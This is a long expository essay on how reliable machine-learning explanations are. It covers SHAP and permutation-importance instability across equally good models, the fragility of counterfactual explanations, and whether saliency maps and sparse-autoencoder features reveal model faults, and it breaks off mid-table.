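Changing the random seed used to train boosted trees can change the explanation. The algorithm adds trees one at a time and fits each to the errors that remain. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable and the first tree splits on $x_1$, that split uses up much of the signal they share, so later trees gain less from splitting on $x_2$. With another seed, $x_2$ may be used first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that at a correlation of 0.9 the input used first should get 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In their experiments with one-split trees the ratio was only 2.0, so the theory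 exaggerates the effect. Even so, on a standard breast cancer data set, the order of one pair of inputs differed between seeds 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

Its main theorem is that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, the same for all models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. To prove this, suppose that one good model relies more on $x_1$ and another relies more on $x_2$. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, so if it is the same for all models, it contradicts one of these two models. The theorem has been checked by computer, but it applies in practice only if good models of both kinds exist.

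Neural networks have further sources of variation, including their random starting weights. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, between near-optimal networks that predicted the same class. Varying the starting weights produced fewer near-optimal networks than other sources of randomness did, but the maps of those networks often differed markedly. For images, requiring slightly more accuracy made little difference to this disagreement within the range tested.

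The choice of model family also affects the explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets and compared their SHAP feature rankings on cases where all five predicted the same class. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census income data, the boosted trees usually ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest.

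The disagreement between model families is weaker evidence than it looks. The logistic regression had an average accuracy of 0.79, against 0.82 to 0.83 for the trees, so its greater excess error may explain some of the disagreement. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the two families. In a follow-up experiment, pairs of boosted models with different seeds agreed perfectly, which the paper presents as proof that training randomness has no effect. But the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so the different seeds probably produced identical models. The comparisons among tree-based models are more informative, because those models had accuracies within about one percentage point of each other and their rankings still differed considerably.

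### Simulations with correlated inputs

None of these studies on real data could check which explanation was right. In June 2026, Bank of England analysts Cickovic and Serafino published *Explainability in machine learning* on the staff blog Bank Underground, using simulated data for which the right explanation was known. They generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In one, the inputs were independent. In the other, most correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, and a few were stronger, which the analysts consider typical of economic and credit data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise.

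The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network to each data set, and explained every model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared the resulting rankings with the order of the true weights, and repeated the exercise 500 times. With independent inputs, all four explanation methods recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, the median rank agreement for the top ten inputs typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three strongest inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no effect ranked high.

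Correlation alone does not explain this loss. If a linear model has the correct weights, shuffling an input raises the error by twice its squared weight times its variance, however strongly it correlates with other inputs. With equal variances, permutation importance would then rank the inputs correctly. So the fitted models must have differed from the true function, or the inputs must have differed in variance. The post gives no test errors, so it is unclear how far the models were from the best possible predictor. The post is good evidence that explanations become less reliable on realistic data, but it does not show that the models that gave wrong rankings were as accurate as a model that gives the right one.

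### Averaging, ranges and groups

One response is to average explanations over many good models. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP importance over at least 25 models with different seeds, which they report brings the rate of reversals below 1%. This requires training all of those models, and it leaves inputs with equal roles tied. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages partial dependence curves over the Rashomon set and adds an interval for how much the average depends on which models are in the set. Unlike intervals from refitting, this interval does not account for the chance that different data would have produced different models. A hundred models may be enough in some cases. For decision trees on one set of bank data, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) found that the ranking from the best 10,000 trees had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from the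 single best tree and 0.64 with the ranking from the best 100.

But a stable average can still be wrong. If an algorithm picks $x_1$ half the time and $x_2$ the other half, the average gives them equal importance, although the outcome in the example depends only on $x_1$. Averaging evenly over the whole ellipse of linear models returns its centre, which on real data is the least-squares fit, so it does no better than ordinary regression. Fisher and colleagues also point out that many combinations of models may be equally good, so combining models may only replace ambiguity about which model to use with ambiguity about which combination to use.

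A range such as model class reliance shows how much good models disagree about an input's importance, and a narrow range can support a firm conclusion. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, whose formula they could not inspect. They looked at models that predict the score well and concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the main factors in it. When inputs are strongly correlated, though, the range may be too wide to be useful, like the earlier range of 1.0 to 8.8. It can also be hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues have efficient methods for linear models but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Another sample might also give a different set of good models, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) argues that some earlier methods do not guarantee stable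 results when the data change slightly.

Grouping correlated inputs often works better. In the example, shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives the pair an importance of 3.0 in the best possible predictor, 2.9 in the model that uses only $x_2$, and 3.0 in $2x_1 - x_2$. Over the whole Rashomon set, the pair's importance stays between 2.7 and 3.2. Grouping can also reveal effects that a list of single inputs would miss. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* notes that a group may rank among the ten most important even when none of its members does.

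However, a group's importance does not show which member matters, and that may be what the scientist wanted to know. Someone also has to choose the groups. *Feature Importance* (2023) suggests starting with one input, adding the most strongly correlated remaining input at each step, and recording how the group's importance grows. Cickovic and Serafino recommend groups with a clear meaning, such as credit behaviour, but warn that defining them can become a research task in its own right when many inputs are correlated.

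Another way to measure an input's importance is by how much it adds to the other inputs. Fisher and colleagues calculate this by shuffling the input's values only among cases that match on the others. In the example, $x_1$ has an importance of just 1.04 even in the best possible predictor, because $x_2$ supplies almost the same information. The number is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that $x_1$ hardly matters.

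### When every good model agrees

Suppose instead that all the good models rely on the same input. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats consistent partial dependence curves across the Rashomon set as strong evidence that an effect reflects the phenomenon rather than an artefact of one model. Such agreement does show that the result doesn't depend on which of those models was chosen. But the models all learned from the same data, so a flaw in the data can distort all of them. If the data set leaks the outcome, every near-optimal model will use the leak, because a model that ignored it would predict too badly to be in the set.

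Missing variables can have the same effect without any mistake in the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) studied about 10,000 credit applicants whose records included a risk score from an outside agency. Every near-optimal decision tree relied on this score, even with the other recorded inputs available. But the records left out variables such as income, which might carry the same information.

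Their method allows for this by widening the Rashomon set. For instance, the true relation between the recorded inputs and repayment may differ between people with high and low incomes. Either relation would predict worse than the best overall model if applied to everybody, so the tolerance has to be large enough to include both. The best tree had an accuracy of 71%. When the researchers included models with an accuracy of 68%, the lower end of the range for the score's importance reached zero. They concluded that other information could easily replace the score. Researchers using the method have to guess how much the missing variables matter, because they can't learn this from the recorded data. Training more models on the same records would not help, so they would have to measure the missing variables.

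## Counterfactual explanations of unreliable models

A counterfactual explanation describes how far an input would have to change to alter a model's prediction. Two models may disagree on that distance even when they agree on which inputs matter. Counterfactual explanations are unusually sensitive to a model's errors because the search looks for the case closest to the original for which the model gives the desired output.

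### How the search magnifies model error

A counterfactual depends on the prediction at a single point, which the search picks because the prediction there has reached the target, whereas partial dependence curves and SHAP values average many predictions. Suppose a program tries 100 altered versions of a case, none of which would really have the desired outcome, and the model wrongly predicts that outcome for 1% of such versions. These errors would hardly affect the average over all 100. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the model is wrong about at least one version is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and the search will then return such a version as a counterfactual.

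The error can be large even with one input. Suppose a patient's true risk of a complication is 0.35 and falls by 0.02 with each unit of treatment. To lower it to 0.25, the doctor needs to give 5 units. If the model's predictions are 0.1 too low, the untreated patient's predicted risk is already 0.25, and the search returns 0 units. If they are 0.1 too high, the predicted risk does not reach 0.25 until 10 units, where the true risk is 0.15. Prediction errors of up to 0.1 can therefore lead to advice anywhere from 0 to 10 units, even though a partial dependence curve from the same model would be off by at most 0.1 at any dose.

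In general, a prediction error of up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the answer by up to $\varepsilon/b$, where $b$ is the true slope. If each unit lowered the risk by only 0.005, the right answer would be 20 units and the search could return anything from 0 to 40.

A narrow error can cause a similar problem. Suppose the model is exact except in a small dip around 1 unit, where it predicts 0.25 instead of 0.33. If 1% of patients fall in the dip, it adds 0.01 × 0.08², or 0.000064, to the mean squared error, which is too little for an ordinary test set to reveal. A thorough search for a counterfactual would still stop at 1 unit.

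The search can also produce inputs far outside the range of the data. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives an example in which a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and an entrance exam. The search looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. For a student with a grade average of 2.7, it returned 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. For another, it returned −1.6. This happened partly because the distance measure treated one grade point as equal to one exam point. When the researchers divided each change by the input's typical spread, the first student's counterfactual became a higher exam score with the same grades. Both of that student's counterfactuals accurately described the network, which produces an output for a grade average of 8.4 even though no student ever had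 one.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured how often classifiers have regions like this near real cases. They call a counterfactual justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same predicted class and the prediction stays the same along that path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region that contains no such training case.

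For each test case, they drew a ball that just reached the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They sampled many points inside the ball, kept those that the model assigned to that class, and linked neighbouring points into chains. They then extended the chains outwards until each reached a training case or stopped growing.

With a random forest of 200 trees, 81% of the test cases in a data set on reoffending had at least one unjustified pocket nearby, as did 63% in a data set on house prices. On average, the pockets contained 27% of the nearby points with the other prediction in the reoffending data and 16% in the house price data. High accuracy did not rule out such pockets, since a small forest with 98% test accuracy on artificial data also had one.

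Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the most exposed cases, where pockets made up at least a quarter of those points. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were justified, and on the house-price data, 84% to 100% were. The lowest figure was 63%, on the small iris data set. Pockets are therefore common, but the three methods mostly avoided them, probably because some of the methods do not simply take the closest point.

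A justified counterfactual can still be wrong. A logistic regression's counterfactuals are always justified, even if its formula is badly misspecified, because each of its classes occupies a single connected region.

### The same search as an attack

Security researchers use nearly the same search to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. If the model's score is linear near the case, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest change that brings it to a target $s$ is

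$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) show that the counterfactual search and two well-known attacks give the same answer with suitable settings. They also compare a counterfactual method that uses a generative model to keep its results realistic with an attack that does the same. The two methods solve the same problem if they share a generative model.

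The true outcome does not appear in the formula. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts differ in two ways, in their relation to the true label and in how close the altered input has to be. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also regard the two as formally equivalent and look for the difference in what the altered features mean to people. For the patient above, 1 unit of treatment is an adversarial example and 5 units is a genuine counterfactual, but telling them apart requires knowing the true risk.

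### Survival after retraining

A counterfactual that depends on a quirk of one model will probably fail in another model trained in the same way. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues tested this in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) on six data sets, mostly about credit and medicine. They computed counterfactuals for one neural network, trained 100 more with either a different random seed or one training case left out, and counted how often the counterfactuals failed in the new networks.

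Searching for the smallest total change had a failure rate on German credit data of 41% after leaving out one case and 56% after changing the seed. On Taiwanese credit data, the rates were 30% and 78%. Another search method had the highest rate, 94%, on seizure data, but its rates on home-loan applications were only 4% and 11%.

A failure rate of about one half is weak evidence against a model. The closest counterfactual lies right at the boundary between two predictions, so if retraining is equally likely to move the boundary either way, half of such counterfactuals will fail, however small the movement. This does not explain rates of 78% and 94%. A likely explanation is selection, because the search tends to find places where this network's boundary is unusually close to the case, and a new network's boundary is unlikely to be as close there.

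Moving further from the original case did not reliably reduce failures, and distance accounted for 1% to 17% of the variation in failure rates. In a linear model, a point further past the boundary is always safer, but in a deep network it may be closer to another boundary. Black and colleagues therefore search around each counterfactual for a point where the network's score is high and changes slowly. This reduced the failure rate to at most 16% in every test, though it typically required larger changes to the inputs. They conclude that "good explanations require good models to begin with".

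Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared more methods and more kinds of change. They trained five networks on each of four data sets and tested each network's counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of that network. The alterations included new starting weights, resampled or mislabelled training data, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights. The table compares the plain search with RobX, which checks the predictions at random points around a candidate counterfactual. If they are unstable, RobX moves the candidate towards a training case with the desired prediction. Distance is the average change per input, in median absolute deviations.

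| Data set | Balanced accuracy of the networks | Plain search: survival | Plain search: distance | RobX: survival | RobX: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97% | 68% | 1.16 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| Diabetes | 72% | 59% | 0.45 | 100% | 1.36 |
| Wine quality | 74% | 60% | 0.31 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Home loans | 73% | 52% | 0.44 | 100% | 0.96 |

No kind of alteration changed more than 5% of the test predictions on average, but between a third and a half of the plain search's counterfactuals became invalid. About a third became invalid even for the breast cancer networks, which had a balanced accuracy of 97%. Nearly all of RobX's counterfactuals remained valid, but they were 1.7 to 3 times as far from the original inputs as the plain search's.

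The results also depended on how the model was altered. One method has a statistical guarantee against small random changes to a network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from new starting weights, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

If a counterfactual holds across several networks, that is evidence that it does not depend on one network's quirks. But this test, like agreement across a Rashomon set, cannot reveal an error that all the networks share.

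### Changing the prediction or the outcome

In the treatment example, treatment lowers the actual risk. But many inputs predict an outcome without affecting it, and changing them alters only the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses symptoms to screen visitors for Covid. Taking cough drops may lower a visitor's predicted risk, but the visitor is just as likely to be infected.

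Advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision is known as recourse. The three researchers propose recommending the cheapest action $a$ for which

$$P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x) \ge \gamma,$$

where $Y^{\text{post}}$ is the true outcome afterwards, $do(a)$ means carrying out the action, and $\gamma$ is a chosen level of confidence. An ordinary counterfactual puts its condition on the prediction instead.

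They compared ordinary counterfactuals with the new method on four simulated data sets with a known causal structure. In three of them, some inputs were effects of the outcome and easy to change. Ordinary counterfactuals achieved the desired prediction in these three, but almost nobody who followed them achieved the desired outcome. One of the three was about programming skill, and the counterfactuals recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as recording more updates. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes more effort. The simulations assumed accurate models, so a better score on ordinary test data would not have solved the problem.

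König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ask what happens when people follow the advice and their data are then used for the next model. In one example, a psychiatric hospital decides whether a patient may spend a day outside. Let $C$ be the patient's general condition, $Y = C + U$ the patient's state that day, and $E = Y + V$ the result of a short mood examination, with higher values better. If $C$, $U$ and $V$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best prediction of $Y$ is $(C+E)/2$. The hospital allows the day outside if this prediction is at least 0.

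A patient with −1 on both the examination and general condition $C$ has a prediction of −1. Suppose it is easier to give different answers in the examination than to improve $C$. The counterfactual is then an examination result of +1, which raises the prediction to 0 but leaves the patient's expected state at −1. As more patients change their answers, the examination becomes less informative. A refitted model relies more on $C$ and eventually rejects everyone with a negative $C$ who followed the advice.

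The researchers also simulated this process with a causal model they had fitted to real data on college grades. After refitting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals but did not change for people who had acted on a cause. The researchers had deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so ordinary counterfactuals may not usually fail this badly.

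Advice to act on a cause can also fail. In another example, an employer accepts applicants whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. The rejected applicants tend to lack autonomy, which nobody measures, so only 18% of them would become qualified by getting a degree. If they get one and make up 20% of the data for the next model, the share of degree holders who are qualified drops to 43%, and the new model rejects them all.

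Scientists can make the same mistake without giving anybody advice. One explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* is that a woman's diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. This correctly describes a neural network, but it isn't evidence that changing her insulin level would change her risk of diabetes. The paper assumes no causal model, and suggests that medical experts who want to choose an intervention may need one.

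### Counterfactual molecules

Chemistry suits counterfactuals better because a molecule's structure determines its properties, so a chemist who replaces an atom changes a cause of those properties and not just an indicator. The model may still make a wrong prediction for the new molecule.

*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) tested this on about 11,000 small molecules. The researchers trained neural networks to predict logP, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in oil rather than water. They took the logP values from a standard formula rather than from measurements, so they could calculate the right answer for any molecule the search produced.

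For each test molecule, they generated every chemically valid structure that differed by one added, deleted or replaced atom or bond, and kept the ten with the largest predicted change in logP. They call a counterfactual truthful if the range of error around its true value does not overlap with the range around the original's. For groups of three networks with an R² that rounds to 1.00, about 95% of the counterfactuals were truthful. For single networks with an average R² of 0.98, 77% were, but this varied considerably between runs. So a small loss of accuracy on ordinary molecules may make far fewer counterfactuals truthful. This is plausible because picking the largest predicted changes also tends to pick large errors.

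The researchers then removed the counterfactuals about which the networks were most uncertain, judging partly by how much the three networks disagreed. This raised the truthful share by about 5 percentage points for the best groups. A much stricter limit on uncertainty left only 5% of the counterfactuals, all of them truthful.

These results hold for small molecules that resemble those in the data and are one edit away from a known structure, and for a property that a formula can calculate. If chemists have to measure the property, they can check a new molecule only by making it or finding it in another data set. The networks' R² was 0.88 for measured solubility and 0.74 for a measured property related to logP. For the second property, the correlation between uncertainty and error was only 0.15, so removing uncertain counterfactuals would do little to remove false ones.

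### What the remedies assume

Many remedies restrict the search to realistic inputs. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025), for instance, replaces parts of a molecule with chemically reasonable fragments from a generative model. Such restrictions would rule out a grade average of 8.4, but they help only if the predictive model is right about realistic inputs. They would not remove the false answer in the earlier example, because one unit of treatment is a realistic dose.

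A realistic counterfactual can make a bad model look better than it is. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) therefore prioritizes faithfulness to the model, so its counterfactuals should be plausible only to the extent that the model has learned plausible patterns. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model so that its counterfactuals become plausible and possible to act on, though the model's predictions could still be wrong.

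Methods that protect against retraining assume that future models will differ from the present one in particular ways. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some allow for randomness in training, others for shifts in the data or limited changes to a model's parameters. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a group of models and requires their average probability for the desired class to reach a chosen level. If many models of the patient's risk had independent errors, averaging them would bring the answer close to 5 units. But if a flaw in the data made them all predict 0.1 too low, the average would be too low by the same amount, and the answer would still be 0 units.

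Causal constraints address the gap between prediction and outcome, but they require the most knowledge. In the notation of *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), an action $a$ changes the inputs by $G_x^\top a$ and the outcome by $G_y^\top a$. The prediction of a linear model with weights $w$ then changes by $w^\top G_x^\top a$, which can be large even when $G_y^\top a$ is zero. Excluding such actions requires knowledge of $G_y$, which even perfect predictive accuracy does not provide.

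The improvement-focused method needs either a full causal model or a correct diagram of what causes what, with no unmeasured common causes. Its inventors acknowledge that scientists rarely have either. In the patient's case, scientists don't know how much each unit of treatment lowers the risk. A clinical trial that measured this would give the answer of 5 units without any counterfactual search.

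## Using explanations to find faults in a model

A faulty model makes its explanation unreliable, but a strange explanation can also be the first sign that the model is faulty, as the ocean microbes were in the cancer study. This is the best argument against requiring scientists to validate a model before they explain it. Validating a model means looking for its faults, so if explanations reveal faults that test scores miss, explaining the model is part of validating it, and scientists are wrong to wait for a good test score before looking inside the model.

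To audit a model this way, a scientist needs only a faithful explanation and some knowledge of what the model should depend on. Whether this works in practice depends on how often explanations reveal real faults and whether people notice those faults.

### Drugs that gave away a diagnosis

In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used the health records of about 50 million Americans to predict who would be diagnosed with certain diseases within three years. For high blood pressure, they meant to exclude everyone who took blood-pressure drugs but had no diagnosis on record, since many of these people probably already had the condition. They then calculated SHAP values for 5,000 patients, summed them for each input, and showed a clinician the inputs with the highest totals.

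Some blood-pressure drugs had high values, although the exclusions should have removed the patients who took them. Alternative spellings, coding errors and missing drug categories had kept some of these patients in the data. The researchers removed these patients and retrained the model, and its AUC on validation data fell from 0.924 to 0.922.

An ordinary test would probably not have found this leak, since the held-out records had the same coding errors and the leak raised the AUC by only 0.002, too little to prompt an investigation. The explanation worked because each input had a plain medical meaning and the clinician knew which ones should not be there.

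Other inputs were harder to judge. Chest X-rays were among the leading predictors of chronic lung disease, and a fall-risk assessment was among those for heart attacks. Grout and colleagues suggest that the assessment may stand in for old age and frailty. But a doctor who orders a chest X-ray may already suspect lung disease, in which case the model's prediction partly reflects that suspicion. Adding up SHAP values over all patients also favours common inputs, so a fault that affects only a few patients could easily go unnoticed.

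A simple external test revealed a much bigger problem, although the SHAP results for diabetes had looked medically sensible. The researchers trained a diabetes model on data from every state except Maryland. Its AUC was 0.92 in the rest of the country and 0.83 in Maryland. Part of the drop may reflect thinner records, since patients averaged 287 entries in Maryland and 521 elsewhere.

### Side markers on chest X-rays

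The best-known success for explanations concerns models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models from the same kind of data as several published ones. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images could therefore act as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data but has no stable connection with the phenomenon.

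The models did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. The researchers then used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction, to look for the reason. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the published images, and the edges of the picture.

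The researchers also trained another kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, which amounts to a counterfactual search. It made the lungs cloudier, as the real disease does, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

To test these suspicions, they edited some of the images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

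In this case the external test showed that something was wrong, the explanations suggested what it was, and the edited images confirmed it. But DeGrave and colleagues also caution against relying on external tests alone, because some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can gain accuracy in both by identifying the patient's sex. The researchers found that networks trained at one hospital could identify sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at another, and that the positive and negative images differed in the patient's position in both data sets. A model that used these shortcuts could pass an external test, so they conclude that models should have to be explained before they are used clinically.

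Researchers can also look for shortcuts by testing the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with "detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 cases in a data set from the others, any model trained on those data could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found both shortcuts in an early public collection and neither in three others that medical professionals had curated.

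A saliency map can draw attention to something nobody had thought of, whereas a detector can find only the kind of shortcut it was built for. The map has this advantage only if it depends on the model and people know how to read it.

### Saliency maps of random networks

An explanation can reveal a fault in a model only if it changes when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether saliency maps do this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained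 on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero on their way back through the network. Its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised, so a hospital that used it to check an X-ray model might get the same picture from a network that had learned nothing. The researchers point out that the maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in an image without using a model.

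Two other methods gave mixed results, for a reason that is easy to work out. One of them multiplies each pixel's value $x_i$ by the gradient of the model's score $S$:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their attributions are zero for every model. Suppose the digit covers 20% of the pixels and two networks have nothing in common. The rank correlation between their attribution maps is still about 0.98 if the signs are ignored, because both maps rank the same 80% of pixels lowest. If the signs are kept, the correlation is about zero.

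Adebayo and colleagues saw this pattern in real networks. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the signed correlation with the original maps had dropped to zero almost as soon as they began. Anyone who judged the maps by eye could have mistaken them for good explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of such tests depends on the images. In its version, each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different from those for the trained one. So the method may be more useful than it seemed in the first tests, but a scientist would have to check it on her own task before relying on it.

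### Readable features in untrained language models

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models. One popular tool for studying them is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that represents the activity of one layer as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. A second language model reads passages that activate an entry, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to identify other passages that activate it. If it succeeds, the entry counts as interpretable.

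In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

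The descriptions of the random networks may have been correct. Even with random weights, a network tends to respond to the same word in a similar way each time, so a dictionary entry may stand for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activity spread over different words or parts of words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the random ones. This measure could distinguish trained networks from random ones, which the usual score often failed to do.

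*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal activity correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on this activity predicted sentiment better than chance.

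A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, since about 12 of every 240 unrelated quantities will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about the words in a sentence, and a word like "awful" reveals the sentiment. The classifier may therefore have found real information, but this is not evidence that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

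The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, as well as with chance. If a hypothetical classifier reached 80% accuracy on a trained network and 75% on a random one, training could account for only five of those percentage points. In the paper's tests of such classifiers, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls it a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may still fit the same network.

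A scientist who works with tabular data can apply the idea by shuffling the outcomes, retraining the model, and explaining the retrained model. If the new SHAP plot looks as orderly as the original, the original's orderliness is no reason to trust it.

### Planted faults

An explanation may depend on the model and still not show what is wrong with it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of faults in image classification networks to find out which ones attribution maps reveal.

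They had the most success with misleading backgrounds. They put every bird in the training data in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The attribution maps for the full pictures closely matched what such a network should produce, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical.

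Wrong labels were much harder to see. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, and the maps for these images were nearly the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels (0.73 to 0.99). An attribution map shows which pixels matter, not whether the answer is right, so a network that has learned to call a certain dog a bird may still depend on the dog's pixels.

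The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Each person saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most said that the background model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Because all the participants saw maps, the study cannot show how much the maps helped.

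The fault in these experiments was also easy to spot, because anyone can see the bamboo in a picture of a dog. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the more realistic case in which the user does not know what to look for. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to an image switched the prediction to the associated class at least 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

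The faulty model's maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it. But the maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag when the model was sound and did not use it. All the methods performed poorly on the blur. For the hand X-rays, similarity to the map that would be right for a faulty model was 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models and only a little higher, 0.65 to 0.81, for faulty ones.

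The researchers also compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, since an unsuspecting user might look only at those. They concluded that the methods gave no clear warning. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar, with similarity values between 0.35 and 0.39 for the hand X-rays. But in practice a user has no second model to compare with, and two sound networks can also have quite different maps.

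Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. They warned some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. One group saw saliency maps, one saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and one saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a property the user named in advance. A control group saw only predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

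| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
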